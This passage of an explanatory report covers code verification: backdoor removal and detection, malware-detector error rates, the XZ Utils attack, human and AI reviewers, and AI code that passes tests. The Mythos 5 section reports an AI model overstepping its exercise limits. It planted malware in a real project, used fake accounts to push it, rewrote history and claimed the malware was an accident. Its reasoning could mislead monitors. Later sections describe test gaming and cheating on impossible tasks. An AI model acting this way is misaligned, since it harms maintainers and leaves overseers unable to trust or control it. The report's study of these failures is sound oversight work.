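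Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, asked whether a defender could remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs. They gave the example of a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Each request looks random, so it will probably miss the bad inputs. The chance of an error in the three requests is at most about 45%, and a majority vote over many repetitions makes the final answer almost certainly right.

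The trick works because addition has a known structure. The theorems also require the correct answers, apart from some noise, to follow a pattern such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that creditworthiness follows such a pattern, let alone good advice from a chatbot. The paper calls its evidence for real-world models preliminary.

How the attacker plants the backdoor also matters. Many attacks on language models work by *poisoning*, which means slipping doctored examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels on those examples, it cannot be cryptographically hard to recover. The model had to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments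 on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may not be available until after an incident or successful testing. The result also does not show how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

Another option is to check the training itself. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggests that a supplier could prove it ran the agreed training method correctly. The customer would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the random numbers used in training, since that alone is enough to plant the backdoors in the second theorem. The customer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one is honest. This approach suits a customer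 who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

### Refusing unreadable code

For ordinary programs, an overseer can take the simpler approach of refusing any code that people cannot read, without having to discover what it hides. This would work very well against iO today, because a program that does almost nothing becomes a 50-gigabyte file, which is easy to notice.

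The rule's drawbacks depend on who applies it. A security company scans programs that other people wrote, and some of those people, such as game makers, obfuscate their code for innocent reasons. The company would block these harmless programs if it refused everything unreadable, but to let them through, it would have to judge code that nobody can easily read.

A company that asks an AI system to write code is in a much better position than the security company, because it can insist on readable source code and do any obfuscating itself afterwards. The AI system therefore has no good reason to submit anything unreadable. For this use, refusing unreadable code seems to be a good policy that loses the company little.

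It does not make the check fully automatic, though. A program can measure the length of names or look for encoded text, but whether a person could understand the code is a matter of judgement. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers must work hard to prevent it. They reprint the winning program from a 1998 contest for obfuscated code, which is almost impossible to read but only translates text to and from Morse code. A careless programmer may write code that is nearly as hard to read. Readable code can also contain a harmful flaw that its readers overlook.

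An overseer also cannot apply the rule to AI models themselves without refusing nearly all of them, because researchers can so far explain only parts of what a large network computes. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like iO, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer could at least examine the whole training process, including the data. In their proof about general programs, a defender who had the secret key used to build the altered function could easily recognise the trigger. It is not yet known whether a training record would be as useful as that key.

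## Microsoft's Project Ire and how much malware detectors miss

Only measurement can show how much malware real detectors miss, because the theorems about detection and obfuscation do not settle it. One of the most informative measurements comes from Project Ire, a system Microsoft announced on 5 August 2025 in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*. Ire tries to work out what a program does without any information about where it came from, a job Microsoft otherwise gives to expert analysts.

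### How Ire reaches a verdict

Most commercial programs and most Windows malware reach users as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. To understand such a program, analysts have to *reverse-engineer* it, or reconstruct its logic from those instructions.

Ire first uses automated tools to identify the type of file, its structure and the parts worth examining. Two existing reverse-engineering frameworks, angr and Ghidra, then build a *control flow graph*, a map of the orders in which the program's instructions can run. A language model works through the program one function at a time and calls further tools as needed. These include decompilers, which translate machine code back into something like source code, and sandboxes, where a suspicious program can run without doing damage.

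Each finding goes into a log that Microsoft calls the "chain of evidence". Ire can also run a validator, which compares the claims in its report with this log and draws on statements written by Microsoft's malware analysts. The final report classifies the file as malicious or benign and sets out the evidence so a person can check it.

In one of the reports Microsoft published, Ire found a list of antivirus process names and a function that shut down processes by name. It correctly classified the file as malicious. It also suggested that another function was a defence against debugging, but the validator marked that claim as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the cause of the error by updating the decompiler's rules.

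The validator checks whether the evidence supports the report, not whether the file is malicious. Microsoft acknowledges that malware classification "lacks a computable validator", so only expert review can settle whether a verdict is right. Many features, such as protection against reverse engineering, appear in both harmless and malicious programs. A malware verdict is therefore a human-interpreted output even when a machine produces it.

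### Known drivers and hard files

Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers have used to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.98. It missed 17% of the malicious drivers (a recall of 0.83) and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones.

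This was a fairly easy test. Somebody had already identified and published every malicious driver, and every benign driver came from Microsoft's update service, so there were probably few doubtful cases. The language models may also have read about some of these drivers during training.

The second test was much harder. Microsoft gave Ire nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review. The files were all newer than the language models' training data. Nearly nine in ten of the files Ire flagged were malware (a precision of 0.89), but it missed about three-quarters of the malware (a recall of 0.26). It also flagged 4% of the benign files.

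Microsoft did not give the number of malicious files, but the published rates imply it. If *b* is the share of files that were malicious, Ire correctly flagged 0.26*b* of all the files and wrongly flagged 0.04(1 − *b*). A precision of 0.89 then means that

0.26*b* / (0.26*b* + 0.04(1 − *b*)) = 0.89,

which gives *b* ≈ 0.55. Out of 4,000 files, about 2,220 were malicious. Ire caught some 580 of them, missed some 1,640, and raised about 70 false alarms. These are derived figures. Because Microsoft rounded its rates, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

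By the same arithmetic, about 49% of the roughly 3,350 files that Ire passed as benign were malicious, compared with 55% of the whole set. A benign verdict was therefore weak evidence that a file was safe, and analysts would still have had to examine all of those files. A flag was far more useful, since it raised the chance that a file was malicious from 55% to 89%.

Microsoft does not appear to have published newer results. Its *Project Ire* page, last changed on 8 June 2026, gives only the figures for drivers. Microsoft says there that the system "will ship as Binary Analyzer" within its Defender organisation. AI models have become much better at working with code since the 2025 tests, so a current version of Ire might miss considerably less malware.

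### When malware is rare

More than half of the hard files were malicious, but malware is far rarer in most places where people would want to use a detector. Suppose Ire made errors at the same rates on a million files, of which 1 in 1,000 was malicious:

- It would catch 260 of the 1,000 malicious files.
- It would flag 39,960 of the 999,000 harmless files.

About 1 in 155 of Ire's flags would be right (260 of 40,220). With the error rates from the driver test, about 1 in 25 would be right. For half of the flags to be right at a recall of 0.26, Ire could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 3,800 harmless files.

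These figures are also derived and are an illustration rather than a forecast. The 4% comes from files that Microsoft's other tools had failed to classify, and ordinary harmless files would probably cause fewer false alarms.

But something similar happens in practice on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python packages. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on features such as how often a package calls security-sensitive functions, and set it to flag about 1% of harmless packages. It caught about 95% of the malware on a benchmark where nearly half the packages were malicious. At those rates, about 99% of its flags would be right.

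They then ran the detector on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Only 354 of these, about 1 in 350, were malicious. The detector caught 246, missed 108 and raised 1,210 false alarms, so its recall was 69% and its precision 17%. The false-alarm rate was about 1% in both tests, so precision fell mainly because malware was much rarer. The lower recall suggests that the new malware resembled the training data less than the benchmark's malware did.

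PyPI's maintainers began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and gave it up two years later because it produced an overwhelming number of false positives, according to Montaruli and colleagues.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. On 91,949 releases from the spring of 2025, a retrained version of the detector caught 180 of 216 malicious releases and raised 781 false alarms. When Montaruli and colleagues allowed only a tenth as many false alarms, it raised about two a day, which a small team could easily review. But it caught only about 2.5 malicious releases a day, or about 92 of the 216 over the 37 days, so it missed more than half.

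A company that looked for sabotage by scanning all the code its AI systems wrote would face the same trade-off, since almost all of that code would presumably be harmless.

### Antivirus products

Antivirus products miss far less in published tests. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer products and 10,000 malicious files, tested in March 2026. Each product scanned the files, and the testers then ran any it had not detected. They counted a miss if the malware made any change to the system that the product did not reverse. The best products missed 2 files (0.02%) and the worst missed 91 (0.91%). The average false-negative rate was 0.21%.

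Scanning alone caught fewer files. With an internet connection, scans missed an average of 3.2% of the files, and the rest of the protection came from watching what programs did once they started. Without a connection, scans missed an average of 8.8%, and one product's missed 44%.

Microsoft's own antivirus product, Defender, missed 7 of the 10,000 files, while Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware in its harder test, largely because the samples were different. AV-Comparatives chose recent malware that telemetry showed was common in the field. It stopped collecting at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, so the products' makers had at least a month to learn about each file. The sample could not include malware that nobody had noticed. Ire's files, by contrast, were the ones left over after Microsoft's other tools had failed.

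Under their rules, the testers start with somewhat more than 10,000 files and remove some that every product detects, which makes the test slightly harder.

Other tests are so easy that they hardly distinguish between products. In AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), 15 products blocked an average of 100% of 401 malicious files found in circulation. Even a product that blocked all 401 could miss up to about 0.7% of files of the same kind, and the test doesn't measure performance on other kinds.

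### Malicious packages on npm

Package detectors have a harder job than consumer antivirus products, because anyone can publish a new package and programmers may install it within minutes. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, compared 11 detectors, some of them in several versions, on packages from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript. They used 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 harmless ones. Five of the detectors illustrate the range of results:

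| Detector | How it decides | Malicious packages missed | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 1.3% | 50.4% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 6.2% | 98.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules, including some that trace sensitive data to the network | 10.1% | 97.0% |
| ProfMal | A classifier examines a graph of the package's behaviour | 22.6% | 97.6% |
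| SocketAI | A language model judges the code, then criticises its own judgement | 55.6% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute most of these differences to a gap between *capability*, what code can do, and *intent*, the purpose it serves. The same function call can start a routine build script or give an attacker control of the computer. Packj flags the capability itself, so it caught nearly all the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, about 86%. Detectors that require stronger evidence of intent raise fewer false alarms but tend to miss more malware.

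About 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique, so hidden code was not the main difficulty. In 21% of the malicious packages, the whole attack was in the installation commands, which many legitimate packages also use for setup.

IntelGuard missed 6% of the malware and SocketAI missed 56%, although both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard retrieves examples of known malware from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports and asks the model to judge the code against them. SocketAI gives the model only the code, then tells it to challenge its first conclusions, which often made it withdraw correct detections. SocketAI also examined no more than 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial product may do better.

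The malicious packages came from academic collections and public security advisories, so all of them had already been caught. This makes every detector look better than it would on undiscovered malware, perhaps IntelGuard most of all, since its threat reports may describe some of the same attacks. Guo and colleagues chose the harmless packages from npm's most downloaded because these are unlikely to contain undiscovered malware and cause more false alarms than randomly chosen packages, which makes the test of precision demanding.

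A detector's results can also go out of date. One version of the detector SAP, trained on a small set of older malware, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard caught more than 91% in every period from 2021 onwards.

### Language models and new packages on PyPI

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with different prompts and settings. The models caught less than half of the malware in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting. False alarms were much more common than missed malware, and most of the flags were wrong in 51% of the combinations.

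Four models made no mistakes under their best settings, but the sample contained only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. A detector that misses a quarter of all malware would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers also tried 10 or 15 combinations of prompt and setting on each model, which gave it that many chances at a perfect score. They limited the harmless packages to 260 lines to match the short malicious ones, but half of the packages in the collection they drew from had more than about 288 lines.

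In their second task, Ryan and colleagues asked the models to identify what made each of their 370 malicious packages malicious. The models missed 29% of the cases in which code ran shell commands, which are visible in the code. They missed 88% of the decoy features, which make a package look useful, and 97% of one kind of misleading package name. Recognising decoys and misleading names requires information about other packages or about the author's purpose. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for people to review. Most of the models they tested were small, and the only proprietary one, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

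Detectors can be fairly precise even on new packages. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Its detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. But nobody reviewed the packages it did not flag, so its false-negative rate is unknown.

### Where the labels come from

All of these rates depend on someone's judgement of which files are malicious, which can be wrong. Guo and colleagues began with 7,787 packages that other collections or advisories had listed as malicious. Three experts reviewed each package and kept it only if at least two agreed that it did something recognisably malicious. They rejected 1,367, or about 18%. A detector that correctly passed those packages as harmless would have been marked wrong under the original labels.

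The new labels are probably better, but they have weaknesses too. The review took about 287 expert-hours, a little over two minutes per package. Rather than reading whole packages, the experts looked at places flagged by GuardDog and another detector, OSSGadget, both of which were also in the comparison. If neither had flagged the harmful part of a package, the experts may have been more likely to reject it, which would make both detectors look better than they are.

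Experts can also be wrong about individual files. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that Ire had disagreed with a human expert several times and turned out to be right. The labels for Ire's second test presumably came from expert review, so a few of the 70 or so detections counted as false alarms may have been correct.

When there are too many files for experts to review, researchers often count how many antivirus engines flag each one and label it malicious if the count passes some threshold. The label can depend on the threshold, because engines give different results. In the March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, one product's online scans detected 99.1% of the 10,000 files and another's detected 88.2%, so their results differed on at least 1,090 files. The results are also not all independent, because ten of the 20 products tested used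 one of three engines. Ten detections might therefore come from only three engines. This method also tends to label new malware as harmless, because few engines recognise it yet.

Undiscovered malware affects the results from live repositories too. Montaruli and colleagues labeled releases using public databases of malicious packages and their own inspection of everything the detectors flagged. They would have counted a malicious release as harmless if no detector flagged it and nobody reported it, so the detector's true recall may have been lower than 69%.

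Some cases would remain unsettled even with better evidence about the code. Of the 31 harmless packages that *MalGuard*'s detector flagged, 25 were test demos and 6 were pranks, including one that started processes on the user's computer to display "Crazy Thursday" messages. The researchers counted the pranks as false alarms but also reported them to PyPI.

The drivers in Ire's first test raise a similar difficulty. "Living off the land" is security slang for attacking a computer with legitimate software instead of malware. A manufacturer may write a driver in good faith, and attackers may later use it. A detector that examines only the file must give the same answer whoever is using it, as with the backup program that an owner or an intruder might install.

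Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the malicious code themselves. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, did this with compiled programs and gave AI models reverse-engineering tools but no source code. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49% of the detection tasks. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models on this benchmark and separately scores how well they avoid false alarms on clean programs. However, planted backdoors may be easier or harder to find than those of real attackers.

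## The XZ Utils backdoor and what code reviewers miss

Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor avoided malware scanners by spending more than two years earning the right to change software that people already trusted. XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data, and most versions of Linux include it. Other programs use its library, liblzma, including, on some systems, the program that handles logins over SSH, the usual way to control a server from another computer. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on those systems without logging in, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

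### How Jia Tan gained control

Lasse Collin led the design of the .xz file format in the 2000s and was still maintaining XZ Utils in 2021 as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October that year, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project their first *patch*, a proposed change to its code. It was harmless, and the patches that followed seem fine even in retrospect.

In April 2022 a correspondent called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin replied that health problems had limited his work and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Another correspondent, Dennis Ens, then urged Collin to hand over part of the project. By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

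The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that they were probably fakes meant to push Collin into sharing control. Jia Tan could add code to the project directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

Other projects had faced similar pressure. In *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*, Willison recounts a story from Hans-Christoph Steiner of F-Droid, which distributes free Android apps. A newcomer submitted a search improvement that users had often requested, and unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. The change turned out to contain a security flaw.

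On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor, disguised as test files, to XZ Utils, and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, included that version in its development branch two days later. Jia Tan also wrote to a developer at Fedora, another distribution, asking for XZ Utils to be updated there.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH login attempts on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. Freund had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory, and over some weeks traced both problems to liblzma. In the public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that Debian's own package had at first seemed to be the cause. The warning was published on 29 March, 34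 days after the first release with the backdoor.

Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, says the attack reached only a very limited set of systems, in a few leading-edge distributions. The Intercept (2024) credited Freund with averting "a large-scale security catastrophe". That seems fair, because the servers that companies depend on mostly run Linux distributions that update more slowly and had not yet adopted the new release.

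### Which checks could have caught it

XZ Utils had human review, automated tests, a public code repository and several distributions that examined new versions before passing them on. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's early patches and was right to accept them, as a perfect checker would have done, because the patches were good.

Once Jia Tan could add code directly, nobody else had to approve it. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, notes that Jia Tan merged the version with the backdoor. A rule requiring a second person to approve every change would have helped somewhat, but that person would probably have been Collin, who trusted Jia Tan by then.

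A careful reader might also have found nothing. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release that distributions downloaded, so the public repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss", as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) put it. The rest was in test files that nobody could read as code. A note in the test directory, written before Jia Tan's involvement, explained that many of the files were made by hand and had no source that was easier to read. A compression library needs such files to test how it handles odd or damaged data. Refusing everything unreadable is a sensible rule for AI-written source code, but here it would have excluded files the project needed for testing.

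The attacker gained influence over the automatic tests. Google runs a free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs to see whether they fail. In March 2023, Jia Tan redirected the service's bug reports about XZ Utils to their own address. In July, Jia Tan switched off one feature of the library during those tests, which may or may not have been part of the plan.

On 4 March 2024 one automatic check, a memory-checking tool, began to report errors at the place where the backdoor started. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix, which the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls a misdirection, "but an effective one". The real fix came a day later, when Jia Tan replaced the test files that contained the backdoor. In the accompanying message, Jia Tan said that the original files had been generated from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.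 This sounds like good practice, and the new version went out the same day. The tool had detected a real problem, but someone had to decide what the errors meant, and the obvious person to ask was the maintainer who had caused them.

The most promising automatic check would have compared the release with the repository. Filippo Valsorda, in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, gives the handover of control as the root cause of the attack and "non-reproducible release artifacts" as a contributing factor. A release is reproducible if anyone can rebuild it from the public source and get an identical file. A program can test this without interpreting the code. In 2024, however, releases like this one routinely contained legitimate files that were missing from the repository, so an extra file did not look suspicious. A strict rule requiring reproducible releases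 would have forced the attacker to put all the malicious code in the repository, where someone would still have had to notice it.

An unrelated cleanup would apparently also have stopped the attack. On 29 February, a developer proposed removing the link through which liblzma reached the SSH program, as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March, but distributions had not yet adopted it.

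### Judging the contributor

Collin's decision to trust Jia Tan mattered most, and all the code available at the time supported it. The better evidence against Jia Tan was outside the code. The correspondents who pushed so hard for a change of maintainer had no history anywhere else, but an overworked volunteer had little reason to investigate them.

After Freund found the backdoor, people also had to judge whether Jia Tan was responsible, because someone could have broken into an honest developer's computer. *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (Delalande, 2024) quotes Freund's view that Jia Tan was either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise, and that the second was less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists. So Freund inferred intent from the conversation around the code.

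If Jia Tan was malicious, every earlier contribution needed another look, not just the two test files, and that included work reviewers had already approved. Delalande hoped that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would more closely scrutinize recent patches involving the same person.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Human reviewers miss many vulnerabilities even without an attacker like Jia Tan. In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to each review the same small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

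Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to flag things. Malware detectors have the same trade-off between catching more real problems and raising more false alarms. The conditions were fairly favourable, since the application was small and the developers knew to look for security problems.

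Code reviewers usually focus on things other than security, such as whether a new feature works. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters in an online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

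That is encouraging, because giving an instruction takes almost no effort. But it also suggests that what reviewers find depends heavily on what they expect to find. Collin would have had to spend two years reading a helpful volunteer's patches as if an attacker had written them.

Both experiments used the kind of flaws that programmers introduce by accident, while the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, was about deliberate ones. Contestants wrote a short C program that appeared to do a set task but secretly did something else. Unlike entries in obfuscated-code contests, these programs had to look clear and innocent to an experienced reader. In the last contest, in 2015, the task came from nuclear disarmament. The program was supposed to compare a warhead's radiation measurement with a reference measurement, and contestants had to make it report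 a match when there was none.

The winning entries show that a skilled programmer can write short, readable code whose harmful behaviour is easy to overlook. They don't show how often this would succeed, because the judges knew every entry was hiding something and nobody tested the entries on unsuspecting reviewers. The judges also gave higher scores to flaws that would pass for honest mistakes. A reviewer who finds such a flaw can fix it but still doesn't know whether to distrust its author.

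### AI reviewers in 2025 and 2026

An AI reviewer can give every change the same attention, and its operator can tell it to assume the worst each time. AI systems have become good enough at this to find flaws that people overlooked. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) tested a system called PRGuard on past *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's members can review before a maintainer accepts them. It reports twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five real projects, each with a working demonstration.

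The paper also points out that evidence of a vulnerability may be in code that the pull request leaves unchanged. Even a careful reviewer can miss it if they see only the new lines. If an AI reviewer labels a change "vulnerable" but identifies the wrong flaw, the programmer may fix something harmless and leave the real problem in place.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 45 AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, according to PentesterLab's newsletter (2026). Agents that could coordinate through a shared forum found many problems that independently assigned agents missed. The two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little, which suggests that there were plenty of flaws that neither group found.

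Unlike tests with planted flaws, neither project can give a false-negative rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains. Claude Opus 4.6 led the benchmark of backdoors in compiled programs in February 2026 with 49%. According to Quesma's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?*, the backdoors were "relatively obvious" and the programs small or medium-sized. Most of the models also flagged many clean programs, and Quesma concluded that the approach was not ready for production.

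Another model has since overtaken Opus 4.6 in Quesma's ranking. The test was also harder than ordinary code review because the models had no source code. A company checking source code from its own AI systems should expect to catch more than half of such backdoors, though probably fewer if a capable AI system wrote them and tried to avoid detection.

The context around code can sway AI reviewers, as it can people. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites several studies in which it changed AI reviewers' verdicts, and one in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

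### Mythos 5 and the fake endorsements

In July 2026 an AI system tried something similar to the XZ attack over a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

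In the worst run, Mythos 5 concluded that a machine in the exercise downloaded software from a particular GitHub project, whose developers had no connection with the test. It sent them a pull request containing hidden malware, then created fake accounts to argue for merging it.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, read the change and posted a warning. Ratner recounts in *the end of open source* that two accounts replied with detailed, plausible technical arguments against it. One account was presented as belonging to an engineer in Germany. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes a message in which the model wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair." According to The Record, the model also rewrote its change history to remove evidence and claimed that it had included the malicious part by accident.

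The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. Human review succeeded here, unlike with XZ Utils, partly because the malware was in the pull request itself and an outsider examined it. But AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI also acknowledges that its own set-up contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules, but in others it misbehaved even with correct instructions.

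The maintainer had to weigh a warning from one stranger against reassurance from several others. A program could have checked whether the new code compiled or passed the project's tests, but not whether the German engineer's argument was sincere. Contributors normally explain their changes, and maintainers rely on those explanations because they don't have time to work out the purpose of every line. An AI system can now produce any number of these explanations and make them appear to come from many different people.

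Asking the AI system directly is not a reliable alternative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task in a simulation, using edited summaries of what the model had done so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

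The model often justified its actions on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who used such assistants would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that reasoning like this can also mislead an automatic monitor that reads it. Anthropic had found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

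The investigators had the model's full written reasoning, which is far more than anyone had for Jia Tan. Even so, AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

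## AI-written code that passes its tests

A stranger had warned the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's pull request. Most changes come without a warning, and the first check on them is usually a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. The code passes if every result matches.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses tests to check AI-written code. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before anyone fixed it, then writes its own fix. The benchmark runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass. It also runs tests that already passed and should still pass, which gives some assurance that the fix has not broken anything else.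 Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

As with the sorting program, passing a test suite is weaker evidence that code is correct than a proof is. It also depends more on the honesty of whoever writes the code. Someone who can see the tests can write code that handles only those cases, and someone who can edit the tests can remove the ones that fail.

### A function that passes every test and is wrong

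Suppose an AI system has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The system writes this:

```
leap(year):
    if year is divisible by 4 then return "yes"
    else return "no"
```

The test suite checks whether 2000, 2019, 2023 and 2024 are leap years and expects "yes", "no", "no" and "yes". The function passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. The tests include a year ending in 00, but 2000 is a leap year under both the function's rule and the correct one. The function is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so its users might not notice the mistake for decades.

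Adding more tests of the same kind raises the chance of catching the bug slowly. The function is wrong about 3 years in every 400, so testing 100 years picked at random from a 400-year period would expose the bug only about 53% of the time.

### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench does not give the model the tests that came with the original fix, so the model cannot write code just to fit them. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether project maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

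In the main comparison, the maintainers saw only code that had passed the tests, and METR counted code that failed as rejected. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

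After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. It varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

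The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed:

- It did not solve the problem, or the solution had bugs.
- It solved the problem but broke something else.
- It was poor code, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Code in the first two groups is wrong, and better tests could in principle catch it. The third group is more a matter of judgement, and it mattered more for some models than for others. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers didn't accept many more of its fixes, mostly because of problems with code quality.

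The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, so some of the gap might reflect taste, but fussiness over finishing touches can't explain most of it. METR checked this by counting a fix as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this easier standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

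The choice of checker also changes how capable a model appears. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes. When the standard was maintainer approval instead, the estimated task length fell to about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length.

The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally use. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. METR found some evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend mostly disappeared when the analysis included only the best model of each period.

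An earlier METR comparison used one model and 18 much larger tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers, so its results are not directly comparable.

### Impossible tasks

Developers can measure cheating by giving a model a programming task that nobody can complete honestly. An honest model would report that the task is impossible. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and developers can tell without reading the code.

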